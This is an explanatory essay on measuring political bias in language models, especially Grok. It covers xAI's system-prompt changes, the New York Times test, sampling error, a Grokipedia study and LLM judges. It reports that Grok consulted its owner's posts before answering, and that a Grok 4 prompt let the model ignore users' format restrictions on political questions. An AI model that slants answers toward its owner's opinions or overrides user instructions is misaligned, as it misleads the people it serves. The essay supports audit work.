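The changes to Grok's system prompt are much better documented. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Some changes followed complaints from Musk. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates instead, which is one of Musk's concerns, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

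Musk's opinions could also reach the answers through search. AFP reported, in an article on SpaceDaily, that Grok looked up his posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. When asked about New York's mayoral election, it noted that one candidate's $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not cite Musk.

### The New York Times test

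The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's system prompts on Grok's answers with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* explains that reporters sent the questions to Grok through its API, together with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They asked the questions repeatedly, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

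By 11 July 2025, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes. A business version of Grok, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

The test recreated changes to system prompts, so it shows that an audit can detect a shift, but not that training data caused one. To test the effect of training data, the reporters would have needed to compare two versions of the model that had the same system prompt and differed only in their training data.

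System prompts can also interfere with a survey directly. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) lets the model ignore a user's format restrictions on subjective political questions. A survey that demands one-word answers may therefore partly measure how often the model ignores the required format.

### How much 41 questions can show

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and treat the 41 questions as independent draws from all the political questions the reporters could have asked. If p is the share of right-leaning answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of that share is

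SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 41, the standard error is 0.078, or nearly 8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points. If a second survey used a different set of 41 questions, the variances would add and the standard error of the change would be 11 points. A model could then move 20 points to the right without producing a statistically significant result.

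Asking the same questions before and after reduces the error, because a question whose answer stays the same adds little noise. If b is the share of answers that flip to the right and c the share that flip to the left, the net shift is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n )

If eight of the 41 answers flip to the right and one flips to the left, the net shift is 17 points with a standard error of about 7. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for surveys of different lengths. The last column assumes that a fifth of the answers flip, equally often in each direction.

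| Number of questions | Share in one survey | Change, with new questions | Change, with the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| 159 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 239 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Graham and colleagues' multiple-choice test had 159 questions, and Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements. Even these surveys could miss a change of a few points, which is about what a prompt writer with mild opinions might cause.

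Real questions are not independent either. If the 41 questions came in groups of five on the same subject, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would count as only about 19 independent questions under the earlier formula for effective sample size. The standard error of a single survey would rise to nearly 12 points. Asking each question hundreds of times gives a more precise answer to that question without making the list of questions more representative.

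The Times result looks less decisive if one counts only the direction of each change. Suppose 21 answers moved right, the fewest that would count as "more than half", and 14, about a third, moved left. If each of these 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31 per cent of the time. The stronger evidence is the pattern by subject, the size of individual changes and the contrast with the version that had no special instructions.

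### Categories chosen in advance

The choice of categories can determine what an audit finds, as a study of Grokipedia shows. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a classifier to estimate the probabilities that each sentence was written by a supporter of conservatives or of liberals. They scored each biography by subtracting the liberal probability from the conservative one and averaging over its sentences. Across the 98,013 biographies they could match with Wikipedia, Grokipedia scored only 0.002 further right than Wikipedia on average, so a general check would have found almost nothing.

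Splitting American politicians by party changed the result. In February 2026, 89 per cent of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53 per cent of Democrats'. An auditor who stopped there might conclude that Grokipedia favours Republicans.

Koch and Posztos used a third category, each politician's voting record in Congress. The apparent rightward lean of a biography rose with the politician's conservatism about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies leaned more to the left than Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and more to the right for the most conservative. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. That would be a tendency of the model rather than an opinion of its owner.

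They also tested for Musk's influence directly. Republicans in races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000 had an average shift of 0.172, which was not significantly different from the 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without its money.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position, a weakness that affects all of these results. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that its author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1. Koch and Posztos also can't tell whether another language model would have written the biographies in the same way, so they can't attribute the slant to xAI's choices.

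### Auditors who share the author's assumptions

A prompt writer who never thought of unpaid care work will probably not include it in an audit. Asking a colleague to do the audit helps only if the colleague overlooks different things. Suppose each of them has a probability h of missing a given subject, and ρ is the correlation between their omissions. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = h² + ρ · h(1 − h)

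If two auditors each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a subject (h = 0.3) and their blind spots are unrelated, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. This rises to about 20 per cent if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and if ρ is 1, the second auditor adds nothing. These numbers are invented, but one auditor from a different background may add more than several from the same office.

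Language models that act as judges raise the same problem, so auditors now often use judges from several companies. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rate the neutrality of articles, so Grok, the model behind Grokipedia, was only one of four judges. They do not claim that their measure of bias is absolute.

When such judges agree, their verdict is less likely to reflect one model's quirks, but it may still reflect assumptions they all share. The datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined had little text in common but contained very similar stances. Judges trained on such data could agree and all put the political centre in the same wrong place. Human raters from different parties are a better check, as long as the auditor reports each group's ratings separately.

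### Disputes over political lean

Auditors also disagree about what a political lean is. The Times test and Timoneda's conversations both found that Grok had become more conservative in some respects. But the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which people read models' answers on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, and both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can move to the right and still seem left-leaning to most readers, and the studies used different questions and model versions.

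The type of question also affects what an audit finds. Timoneda cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A referendum concerns a specific law with costs and details, while questionnaire items often concern general principles.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as unequal treatment and rejects the left–right scale as a measure of it. Under this definition, a model that criticises everyone equally harshly is not biased. The test gives a model matching requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and a judge looks for differences in tone and framing between the answers. A separate score measures how helpful the answers are, because a model could otherwise appear consistent by hedging every time.

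By this standard, Grok 4.1 Fast was the most consistent of the seven commercial models tested, scoring 47.4 per cent, and Grok 4.3, from the same company, was the least consistent, scoring 25.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, though Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. The method requires someone to decide which subjects are equivalent, and people on different sides may reject a pairing.

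An auditor can avoid some of the dispute over where the political centre lies by applying the same measure to a model before and after training on one person's dataset. Subtracting one score from the other cancels any error in where the scale puts the centre. The difference can show that answers about the minimum wage moved to the right, but people who place the centre differently will still disagree about whether the model became more or less biased.
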